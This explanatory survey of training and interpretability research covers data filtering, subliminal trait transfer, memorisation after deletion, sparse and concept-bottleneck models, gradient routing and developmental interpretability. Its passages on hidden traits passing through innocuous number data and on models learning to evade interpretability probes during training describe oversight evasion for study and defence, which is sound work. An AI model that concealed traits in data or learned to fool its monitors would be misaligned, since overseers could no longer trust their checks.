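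To label tokens, Rathi and Radford selected about 600 medical features from a sparse autoencoder. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with any medical activation, so that the label could cover all of "insert the catheter", not just the last word. Running this procedure on an entire corpus would take too much compute, so they labelled a sample and used it to train a classifier that needs much less.

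They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, the model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. The figure for document filtering was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology but had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

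After training to refuse medical questions, the model with placeholders refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary requests. This is evidence against the worry that a filtered model can't refuse dangerous requests because it doesn't recognise them. Rathi and Radford suspect that the model was distinguishing familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It was worse than the unfiltered model at telling neurology from infectious disease, so developers may not be able to set different rules for different filtered topics.

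Both experiments relied on the assumption that a model learns a subject from text about that subject, which worked well enough for biology and medicine. But Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some text improves a capability without containing any of the relevant knowledge, and a filter based on that knowledge will miss it.

### Why the data do not settle what a model learns

Two networks can perform equally well on the same training data and still work differently inside, so they may behave differently on new inputs. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers who try to align a model by choosing its data therefore need to know how data shape its internal structure.

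They illustrate the problem with a result from Bayesian statistics. Suppose a simple solution has a slightly higher loss than a complex one. With n training examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is approximately

(complexity difference) × log n − (loss difference) × n

If the complexity difference is 5 and the loss difference is 0.01, the formula gives about 34.5 − 10 = 24.5 at 1,000 examples, which strongly favours the simple solution. At 10,000 examples it gives about 46 − 100 = −54, which strongly favours the complex one. The kind of data is the same in both cases, so if the developer didn't intend the simple solution, reading the examples won't reveal that it is favoured. The formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner, and gradient descent may behave differently.

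Subliminal learning, a more surprising problem, occurs when a model picks up a trait from another model's output that appears unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) uses the same three steps. First, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. Next, they discard any reply with a visible trace of the trait. Finally, they fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the original model, on 10,000 of the remaining examples and ask it questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" The student now favours cats more often, although its fine-tuning data contained only numbers.

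Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect fragile in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small correction to them, whose size depends on a setting called rank. With wolves as the trait, the model mentioned them in 8.9% of answers before training, 20.8% after training at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The rank 32 figure dropped to 12.9% without the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights.

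In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did get transfer when they trained all the weights, so LoRA is not strictly necessary. Their model was much smaller (160 million weights) and had no assistant training, which may explain the difference. They also found transfer, though much weaker, between models with different initial weights, training data and designs, contrary to the earlier suggestion that teacher and student must start from the same weights. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students preferred the animal more than every comparison student did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When initial weights and data order both differed, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

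The feature of the data that carries the trait also seems to vary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, which suggests that their order matters. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random one, keeping only how often the teacher used each number. In one family of models, 40 to 92% of the transfer survived, and in another, only 5 to 36% did. Someone inspecting the data could notice unusual number frequencies, but these would not suggest that the trait involved cats.

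Sometimes the text contains no signal. In one common form of training, the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token, so someone who read only the text would see only the student's own words. Tang and colleagues found that preferences pass from teacher to student this way too, and with less training.

Inspectors do better when they have a model as well as the data. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Hu and colleagues recovered a teacher's hidden trait from its data by optimising prompts. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) compares the weight changes produced by several datasets from one teacher. The method assumes that a hidden trait changes the weights in much the same way across datasets, while the skills they teach, such as coding or conversation, vary. It may work even when inspectors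 don't know the trait in advance, but it requires training on the suspect data first.

### When deleting data exposes other data

Deletion can have side effects too. Borkar and colleagues inserted email addresses into Wikipedia text, each appearing once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) on the result. They gave the model 25,000 prompts and collected every training address it produced. Then they deleted those addresses from the data, fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the prompts. The new model produced training addresses that the first had not. The prompts stopped producing training addresses only after four rounds.

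Fine-tuning has some randomness, so different addresses might have appeared anyway. To check, the team trained five more models without deleting anything. These revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a deletion. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed others. The newly exposed addresses were already fairly predictable to the first model, so they were probably close to being memorised from the start.

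Adding addresses was risky as well. When Borkar and colleagues increased the number of addresses tenfold, the model produced up to about seven times as many of the original ones. Later training on similar names could also make the model reproduce an address that it had seen earlier but not yet reproduced. Removing the later text with overlapping names prevented all but 10 of 177 such cases.

These experiments covered only email addresses and fine-tuning. Still, they show that a developer who honours one person's deletion request should test the new model for everyone else's data, including data from earlier training stages.

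### What inspection can still establish

Inspection is most reliable for determining what the data contain. A search can prove that a phrase is present and count its occurrences, and a classifier with known error rates can estimate how much of the text covers a topic. A developer can also record which model wrote each synthetic dataset. This record may be more informative than the text itself when a trait could be hidden in the text.

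There is better evidence that inspecting the data can predict which facts a model will learn than which tendencies it will develop. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so a model trained without them lacks knowledge that is hard to restore. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests don't require such knowledge. Two other teams removed toxic or harmful text from pretraining and found that, after safety training, their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. The explanation is still a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results.

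To find out how a set of documents affects a model, a developer has to train one model with them and one without. Using small models makes this practical, but the results may not hold for larger ones. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering worked better on larger models, so a trial on a small model would have underestimated its effect.

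## Designing and training a model to be easier to read

Even when developers choose the data, training can organize what the model learns in any way that lowers the loss. To make the model easier to read, developers can restrict how it organizes what it learns from the start, instead of training an ordinary model and then searching it for features and circuits.

Ordinary training puts little pressure on a network to be readable. A network usually has more features to represent than neurons, so it stores several of them in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs to represent three features. It can represent them as three arrows at 120 degrees to one another. When one feature is active at strength 1, the readings along the other two arrows are −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. Later layers can ignore negative readings, so this causes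 few errors if the features rarely occur together. But each neuron responds to more than one feature, so neither has a single clear meaning. The essay *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* points out that this packing is efficient, so preventing it may make a model less capable.

Developers can build readability into three places. In the architecture, they limit what the network can compute, for example by allowing each neuron only a few connections. In the training objective, they add a penalty for being hard to read:

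total loss = prediction loss + λ × readability penalty

A larger λ makes readability count for more. In the routing of gradients, they control which weights each training example can change.

An architectural limit always holds, but it may rule out useful computations, and developers may only discover this after training. A penalty is more flexible, so a model may become readable on easy inputs but incur the penalty on hard ones. Xu warned that a model may also lower the penalty without becoming any clearer. For example, *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* describes a neuron that responds to only one arbitrary token. Such a neuron would pass a test for having a single meaning but would explain very little.

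### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each ordinary training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, a matrix containing 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 that could keep two weights would become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. They allowed every weight to be nonzero at first, then gradually lowered the number allowed. They still computed gradients for the zeroed weights, so those weights could become nonzero again. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

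Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream. Spreading a concept over many neurons would use up scarce connections, so training tends to avoid it.

To measure readability, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They trained an on-off switch for every node (a neuron or a single channel into or out of a layer) to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes left on. They held each switched-off node at its average activation, so it carried no information about the current input. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer.

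Gao and colleagues found that circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The sparse circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

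Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets in 20 tokens would give an average of 0.1, but in 200 tokens only 0.01. If this explanation is right, the model should close a very long nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete model did make this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

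That test is important because pruned circuits can mislead. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on three English tasks and found clearly smaller circuits in sparse models on two of them. Drori then gave the pruning method a nonsense task in which the next word should be "is" after a phrase with a man's name and "when" after one with a woman's name. The model had never learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

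Drori also looked at sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". During pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. The original model doesn't rely on this shortcut, since it gave the right answer an average probability of 81% even when both people had the same gender. Drori pruned it 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits were small and easy to read but gave the right answer almost no probability in the same-gender sentences, which shows that they used a different method from the model's.

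Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. Drori's version also set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average, which produced smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful. The 16-fold figure still depends on pruning, so nobody knows how much of it would remain with a stricter method. The long-list mistake is better evidence because the team confirmed it in the complete model.

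Another way to avoid pruning is to study single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) set non-zero weights in the MLP layers to zero, one at a time. A language model used the places where the predictions changed most to write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after an opening quotation mark". The researchers then restored the weight only where the rule applied, and afterwards only where it didn't.

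Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.002 above its original value, the rule has recovered 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else recovers 10%, the score is the smaller of 0.80 and 1 − 0.10, which is 0.80. A rule passed if it scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text. Without the limit on how much text it could cover, a rule that always applied would recover the full effect without explaining anything about the weight.

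| Model | Rules that pass on the text used to write them | Rules that pass reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, Pythia with 70 million weights | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training makes a large difference here, especially between the two story models, which share an architecture. Most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable short description, though. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

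Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Adding weights while keeping the number of non-zero ones fixed shrinks the circuits and improves the predictions, but the team could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect to build leading models this way. Leo Gao writes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to pretrain a special model is a downside, but one worth accepting because the method makes the circuits so clean.

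Sparse models may therefore be more useful for studying ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed a quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from double to single and carried the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) avoids training a second model by splitting an ordinary model's weights into sparse factors.

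### Steerling-8B and named concepts

A concept bottleneck makes a model express its predictions in terms of concepts that people have named in advance. The idea began with classifiers. A bird classifier might first estimate whether concepts such as "red wings" and "long beak" apply, then use only those estimates to name the species. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, applied the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights made by Guide Labs.

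The first step was to build a list of concepts. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and software grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts covering subjects, tone and other qualities. In a small blind test, people saw words typical of a concept and rated how well different names fitted them. The automatically generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. A smaller model then labelled the full training data with these concepts.

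Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in tokens hidden at random and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. Just before the output, a concept module splits the final list of activations into three parts:

final activations = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each concept has its own direction, and the module estimates how active each concept is. There are three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones, and the model learns the unnamed ones without labels. Since the output layer only multiplies and adds, the score of every possible token is a sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. For example, a score of 3.5 for "goal" might be made up of 2.0 from "football", 0.6 from other named concepts, 0.7 from unnamed ones and 0.2 from the remainder.

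This sum is always exact because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave out, so it would be exact even if the concepts meant nothing and the model depended entirely on the remainder. Madsen and colleagues therefore randomly removed parts of the remainder during training to make the model depend on it less. Removing it completely reduced the model's capability too much.

Three more loss terms shape the concepts. The first rewards correct labels. A label applies to a whole passage, so the model combines its per-token estimates into the probability that the concept appears at least once. For estimates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The second trains the unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones miss, and the third penalises overlap between the two groups.

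A concept can also pick up a hidden second meaning. For example, "sports" might also carry information about gender if that helps prediction. To limit this, the team often replaced the model's concept estimates with the correct labels during pretraining. They phased this out in mid-training, since nobody supplies labels when the model is in use.

### What Steerling-8B costs in capability

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size. The two columns below use different sets of benchmarks, so the scores are comparable only within a column.

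| Model | Base model, average of seven benchmarks | After instruction training, average of six |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | Not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version of Steerling-8B has a higher average score than LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek, the models closest to it in training compute. Its lead comes from one benchmark of school mathematics problems, on which it scored 44.4%, compared with 13.1% for LLaMA 2 and 17.4% for DeepSeek. Without that benchmark, the averages would be 52.9 for Steerling-8B, 54.0 for LLaMA 2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek. The other four models are well ahead, though they used much more compute. After instruction training, Steerling-8B also falls behind DeepSeek.

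These models also differ in their data and training methods, so the gaps don't isolate the effect of the concept module. To measure that effect, the team trained smaller models with and without the module, using both diffusion and ordinary next-token prediction. They conclude that the module worsens performance by a small amount that stays fixed as compute grows. One reason is that the module takes up about 89% of a model with 10 million weights but only 4% of Steerling-8B. Because its share is so large in the very small models, including them may make the improvement with size look steeper than it is. A better test would compare Steerling-8B with an otherwise identical model without the module, but the team didn't train one.

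### How its readability changed during training

The team measured Steerling-8B's readability after each training stage. Lower is better for the first two scores, and higher is better for the others.

| Score | After pretraining | After mid-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting concepts | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed concepts | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
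| Share of the output score carried by concepts | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between a concept's name and its typical words, out of 5 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The third score, 0.893, counts named and unnamed concepts together. Most of that 89% could come from concepts without names, so the score does not measure how much of a prediction people can follow.

Overlap rose by 85% in post-training, even though the loss still penalised it. If "chemical weapons" is a named concept but unnamed concepts carry the same information, the model may still use much of that knowledge after someone switches off the named one. Madsen and colleagues aren't sure why overlap rose, but they suggest that a user's question and the assistant's answer often involve different concepts, while neighbouring passages of ordinary text usually share them.

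Overlap had also jumped in the last third of pretraining, when the developers hid more of the text and supplied fewer correct labels. Their small trial runs had not shown this increase. Developers therefore need to check a model's readability at every stage, even if they designed it to be readable.

Xiaocong Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that even a perfect concept layer would not be enough, because it shows only one step of a long computation. Steerling-8B can show that "refund" raised the score of the next word, but not how the earlier layers decided that a refund was due. Yang proposes models with several readable checkpoints, so that a company could inspect and correct the refund amount before its assistant acts on it. Such a model would be more useful for auditing, but nobody has built one with the range of a general assistant.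 Yang concedes that it would need a set of symbols covering almost every subject, which is very hard to write. Madsen and colleagues say that their own model does not make every neuron and attention head understandable.

### Gradient routing

Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing in 2024. The method controls where in the network a model stores what it learns, whereas concept labels specify what the model should represent. A developer could use gradient routing to isolate knowledge of dangerous viruses.

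1. Reserve a region of the network, such as some of the neurons in several layers.
2. Label the training examples that are about dangerous viruses.
3. Run each example through the whole network and compute the loss as usual.
4. On labelled examples, multiply the gradients of all weights outside the region by zero, so that only the region changes. On other examples, let every weight change.
5. After training, delete the region by setting its output to zero.

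Suppose one weight inside the region and one outside it both start at 0.50, and the step size is 0.1. A labelled example gives the inside weight a gradient of 3 and the outside weight a gradient of 2. Ordinary training would change them to 0.20 and 0.30. With routing, the inside weight still becomes 0.20, but the outside weight stays at 0.50.

Deleting the region should therefore remove most of what the model learned from the labelled examples, while the rest of the network keeps what it learned from other text. General performance may drop a little because the remaining weights were trained with the region present. A short training run on ordinary text can recover some of the lost performance.

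Labels will never be complete, and an unlabelled document about viruses can change every weight. Cloud and colleagues found that routing still worked when they labelled only some of the relevant data, probably because the region has already learned to predict such text, so the loss is low and the other weights change less. If so, routing has an advantage over data filtering, where the whole model learns from any document the filter misses.

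Routing also produces two models from one training run, the complete model and a reduced one without the region that holds the routed knowledge. The developer could give the complete model to approved researchers and the reduced one to everyone else. Routing makes the model easier to read only in a limited sense, because the developer knows where the knowledge is but not how the region uses it. The rest of the network can also learn related skills from ordinary text, so the developer still has to test the reduced model.

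### Training on what a tool shows

In gradient routing, a person or a classifier decides in advance which examples to treat differently. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes using interpretability tools to guide each training step. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. Goodfire, which develops such tools, wants to see what a model is about to learn from an example and then choose which parts it should learn.

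Its example is a text that solves mathematics problems in the voice of a pirate. Training on many such texts would improve the model's mathematics and also make it talk like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire calculates how strongly the gradient acts on each feature of a sparse autoencoder:

effect on a feature = average over tokens of (feature's activation × match between its direction and the gradient)

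The developer can then keep the changes to mathematics features and block those to pirate features. A language model following written principles could make these choices for every example. This would be especially useful in reinforcement learning, where developers have no responses to inspect beforehand.

The main objection is that a tool may stop measuring what it did before once training depends on its output. Hubinger's robust-to-training transparency would solve this problem. Goodfire accepts that models learn to evade a probe when training penalises whatever it detects. It also reports that removing the pirate direction from the gradient eventually fails, because training on the examples still rewards pirate speech and the model learns another way to represent it.

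To reduce hallucinations, or invented facts, Goodfire ran its probe on a frozen copy of the model and used the result as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model being trained can affect the frozen copy's activations only through the text it writes, so hiding a falsehood inside its own network doesn't increase its reward. It could still learn to write falsehoods that the probe misses. Goodfire reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model.

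After Steerling-8B's pretraining, Madsen and colleagues tried to make the model write about a given concept by adding that concept's direction to its activations. Some less common concepts never became active in the concept module, however large the addition. The team then trained the module to activate a concept whenever they added its direction. The module could have learned to do this without the concept affecting the text, so they added a second loss that favoured words typical of the concept.

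In a comparison of two runs of 10 billion tokens, one with this extra training and one without, a language model judged the resulting text on two scales from 0 to 2. The extra training raised the score for expressing the concept from 1.208 to 1.244 and the score for quality from 0.989 to 1.139. Most benchmark results barely changed. The improvement is modest, but the judge read the text and not the module's report, so changes to the report alone could not have produced the improvement.

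Drori's results on pruning support the objection. Drori's search optimised an explanation without changing the model's weights, but a similar problem appeared. The search found circuits that scored very well on size and task loss but misdescribed the model. Drori concluded that researchers should not optimise these two measures alone.

Training with a tool also makes it less useful as an independent test. If developers use a probe to train a model to be honest, a good result from the same probe is weaker evidence that the model is honest. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. This helps only if the tools fail in different ways, because two probes that measure honesty along similar directions could miss the same lie.

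The results so far favour methods that measure success by something the model can't change directly, such as its text or a frozen copy's activations. These results are about hallucinations and choice of topic in models that weren't trying to deceive anyone, so they don't show whether the methods would work on a model that was.

A tool can also become outdated when training puts no pressure on the model to fool it. Goodfire says that the meaning of a model's components drifts during training, and calls this perhaps the most challenging problem for its plans. A feature that represents pirate speech at one step may represent something else many steps later, and a rule that blocks changes to that feature would then block learning it was not meant to block.

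## Following a model through pretraining

The drift that worries Goodfire is also a problem for researchers who study only the finished model. A component may have been important early in training but contributed very little since, and they can't tell this from the final weights alone.

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra suggested that a structure in a trained network could mislead people who don't consider how it developed. She compared this to the European belief that a nesting bird was honoured to raise a cuckoo's chick. People saw the bird as a victim only when they considered how cuckoos had evolved. A structure in a network might be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training that never had a use. It might also have mattered mainly because something else couldn't form without it. Saphra advised repeating any analysis of a finished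 model on several earlier checkpoints, though she accepted that some simple claims don't need this, such as the claim that a neuron is active on a certain kind of word.

### Two structures with a history

Class-selective neurons are a good test of the argument. These are neurons in an image classifier that respond much more strongly to one class, such as cats, than to the others. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, measured selectivity as

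(average response to the favourite class − average response to the rest) / (sum of the two)

A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. In the early and middle layers of a finished network, removing the most selective neurons does less damage than removing neurons at random, even though a classifier might seem to depend on them.

Ranadive and colleagues followed ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, through 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. It then fell in the early and middle layers over the next few epochs, but stayed high in the last layers, which predict the class. Removing selective neurons from the early and middle layers hurt the network's performance more in the first epochs than later.

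The team then added a strong penalty on selectivity in those layers. The network was clearly less accurate throughout training when the penalty applied from the start, but did about as well as an ordinary network when it applied from the end of the first epoch or later. The selective neurons in the finished model therefore seem to be left over from a short period in which the network needed them. Nobody knows why it needed them, and a strong penalty at the start might also disrupt learning in other ways.

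Saphra also used this example in *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (Quanta Magazine, 2025), saying that a model performs better if researchers prevent selective neurons from developing. That is true of some networks. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) reduced selectivity in a smaller classifier and raised its accuracy by over 2%. In ResNet-50, however, a weak penalty on selectivity made little difference, and a strong one applied from the start of training hurt performance. All of these results concern image classifiers, so they may not apply to language models.

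A model's training history can also suggest that a structure matters even if it looks unimportant in the finished model. In BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, some attention heads link verbs to their subjects or objects. Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* describes a comparison of 25 finished BERT models that found no correlation between the strength of this pattern and the models' grammatical ability. But checkpoints showed that the pattern appeared abruptly about 20,000 steps into training, and that scores on a grammar test jumped just after it levelled off.

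Saphra and her co-authors then changed the training to test whether the pattern caused the jump in grammar. Both appeared earlier when they encouraged the pattern, and the model's grammar stayed poor throughout training when they suppressed it. The 25 finished models may have been too similar for a correlation to show.

### Released checkpoints

Few developers publish the checkpoints this work needs, and Saphra told Quanta Magazine that access to more than one training run of a large model is even rarer. Biderman, Khan and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that habit is also an obstacle, because most researchers treat models as fixed objects.

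Most of the studies below use Pythia, a family of 16 models with 154 public checkpoints each. The checkpoints are close together at first and then come every 1,000 steps, and each step covers about 2 million tokens. All the models saw the same data in the same order, so a difference between two sizes at the same step can't come from the training data. The Pythia models are small by current standards and trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Olmo 3 is closer to a modern model, but its public checkpoints don't cover the first steps.

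In *LensLapse*, Okada, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) built a web tool for browsing such checkpoints with the logit lens, which passes the activations after any layer directly to the model's output layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. They gave a Pythia model with 70 million weights the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". "Tokyo" first became the top prediction at step 8,000, but lost that place for most of steps 12,000 to 56,000. Its probability fell to 0.030 during that period and was 0.082 at the end of training. It was the top prediction at only 10 of 38 checkpoints. Someone who tested the model only at step 32,000 might have concluded that it had never learned the fact.

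On the prompts tested, the model learned to complete simple code first (step 1,000), then idioms and grammatical agreement (steps 2,000 to 3,000), and facts about capitals last (steps 8,000 to 32,000).

### Matching features between checkpoints

The logit lens makes checkpoints easy to compare because the vocabulary never changes, but features are harder to compare because their directions drift between checkpoints. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe or sparse autoencoder trained on one checkpoint therefore works less well on another. Training a new sparse autoencoder for every checkpoint doesn't solve the problem, because it produces separate dictionaries with no link between their entries.

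A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once. It works as follows:

1. Give the same text to every checkpoint and record the activations at one layer.
2. Combine all these activations into a single list of feature strengths, most of them zero.
3. Rebuild each checkpoint's activations from that shared list, using a separate set of directions for each checkpoint:

activations at checkpoint t ≈ sum over features of (shared strength × that feature's direction at t)

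Feature 500 is then the same feature at every checkpoint, even if its direction changes. Suppose it represents plural nouns and has a strength of 2 on the word "teachers". If its direction has length 0 at the first checkpoint, 0.5 at the second and 1 at the third, it contributes 0, 1 and 2 to the three sets of activations. Training penalises strength multiplied by length at each checkpoint, so the length shrinks towards zero wherever the feature isn't needed. Researchers can use the lengths to estimate when the feature formed.

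In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. To check that the length of a feature's direction is a fair measure, they also trained ordinary probes for each feature at each checkpoint. The probes made fewer errors when the direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error.

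A crosscoder might still merge two unrelated features or split one in two. Ge and colleagues argue that training should discourage merging because it would make the reconstruction worse, but they did find some split features. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies a crosscoder to the weights that turn activations into words. There too, more than one set of sparse features can fit the same model.

### The order of learning

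Ge and colleagues found few new features in the first 1,000 steps, although the loss fell quickly. In this period the models were mostly learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow it. Their predictions soon closely matched these statistics, and the loss approached the lowest value possible using only these statistics.

New features began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A feature's direction before this point was almost unrelated to its direction afterwards. Directions then changed more slowly, and most features lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints.

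Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those that help continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. When a language model rated 100 features for complexity, the more complex ones tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

The team also traced features the model uses to match a verb to its subject, as in choosing "are" after "The teachers near the desk". Features for plural nouns formed first. Features that recognise where a phrase such as "near the desk" ends formed later, and the model then came to rely on them. Removing a few dozen features disrupted the skill, and the model retained it when the team kept only a few dozen.

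In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared two or three checkpoints at a time in models with about 1 billion weights. They chose moments when accuracy on subject-verb agreement or the activations changed sharply. In Pythia, accuracy rose from near chance to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, which fits Ge and colleagues' timing.

They then estimated how much the right answer depended on each feature at each checkpoint and converted each feature's estimates into shares across the checkpoints. A feature that responds to the letters "-ans", as in "vans", had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, so it mattered most at the start. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. Many early features responded to particular word endings or single words such as "woman", and later ones to whole grammatical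 categories. This shift continued long after accuracy had stopped rising, so benchmark scores would not have shown it.

During the pretraining of BLOOM, a multilingual model, features shared between languages replaced many features specific to one language. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese came to share many features, but Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, perhaps because their agreement rules are more complex.

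These histories depend on which checkpoints researchers choose and how people label the features. Each added checkpoint takes more compute, which limits how many researchers can use, and crosscoders can miss changes that happen between widely spaced ones. An untrained network is a useful control because sparse autoencoders can find plausible features even in random weights, as Biderman and colleagues note. Ge and colleagues found such features at step 0, and most faded during training.

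### Induction heads

Crosscoders show when features appear, but not whether those features give the model a new ability. The best evidence on that question comes from induction heads, such as the one that raised the probability of "Petrenko" in the "Olga" example.

These heads can continue any repeated sequence, including names the model has never seen. To test this, researchers can give the model a repeated random sequence, such as A B C A B, and check whether it predicts C. The tokens are random, so the model can't rely on patterns memorized from its training data.

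Olsson and colleagues, who studied 34 models in 2022, measured a broader skill called in-context learning, the ability to make use of earlier text. Their score is

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

If the loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, the score is −0.4, which means the extra text multiplied the typical probability of the right token by about 1.5. The subtraction removes most of the effect of skills unrelated to using a long context, such as knowing common words.

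In models with more than one layer, the score changed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Kendiukhov (2025) reports in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that the gain from extra text was under 0.15 before the change and about 0.4 after it, whatever the model's size. Induction heads formed in the same period, while the total loss showed only a small bump.

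Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because they share a cause, and removing the heads from a finished model would show only that it uses them now. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed how easily the heads could form. Normally, a one-layer model can't form induction heads, because they need the record of previous tokens that another head makes in an earlier layer.

Attention heads search by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one. In the "smeared key" design, each key also contains part of the key from the position before. If B follows A, B's key therefore contains part of A's key, and one layer is enough to find B when A appears again. One-layer models with this change developed the in-context learning they otherwise lacked, and deeper models, which develop it anyway, did so earlier.

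This is strong evidence that the ability to form induction heads controls when in-context learning improves. It doesn't quite prove that the heads alone produce the improvement, since the smeared key makes any computation that needs the previous token easier.

Barez and colleagues describe a study in which some induction heads later turned into heads that represent the task shown in a prompt's examples. These heads then accounted for most of the model's in-context learning, its ability to learn from such examples. In small models trained on artificial data, in-context learning sometimes disappeared later in training as the models memorised the answers in their weights, even though the loss was still falling.

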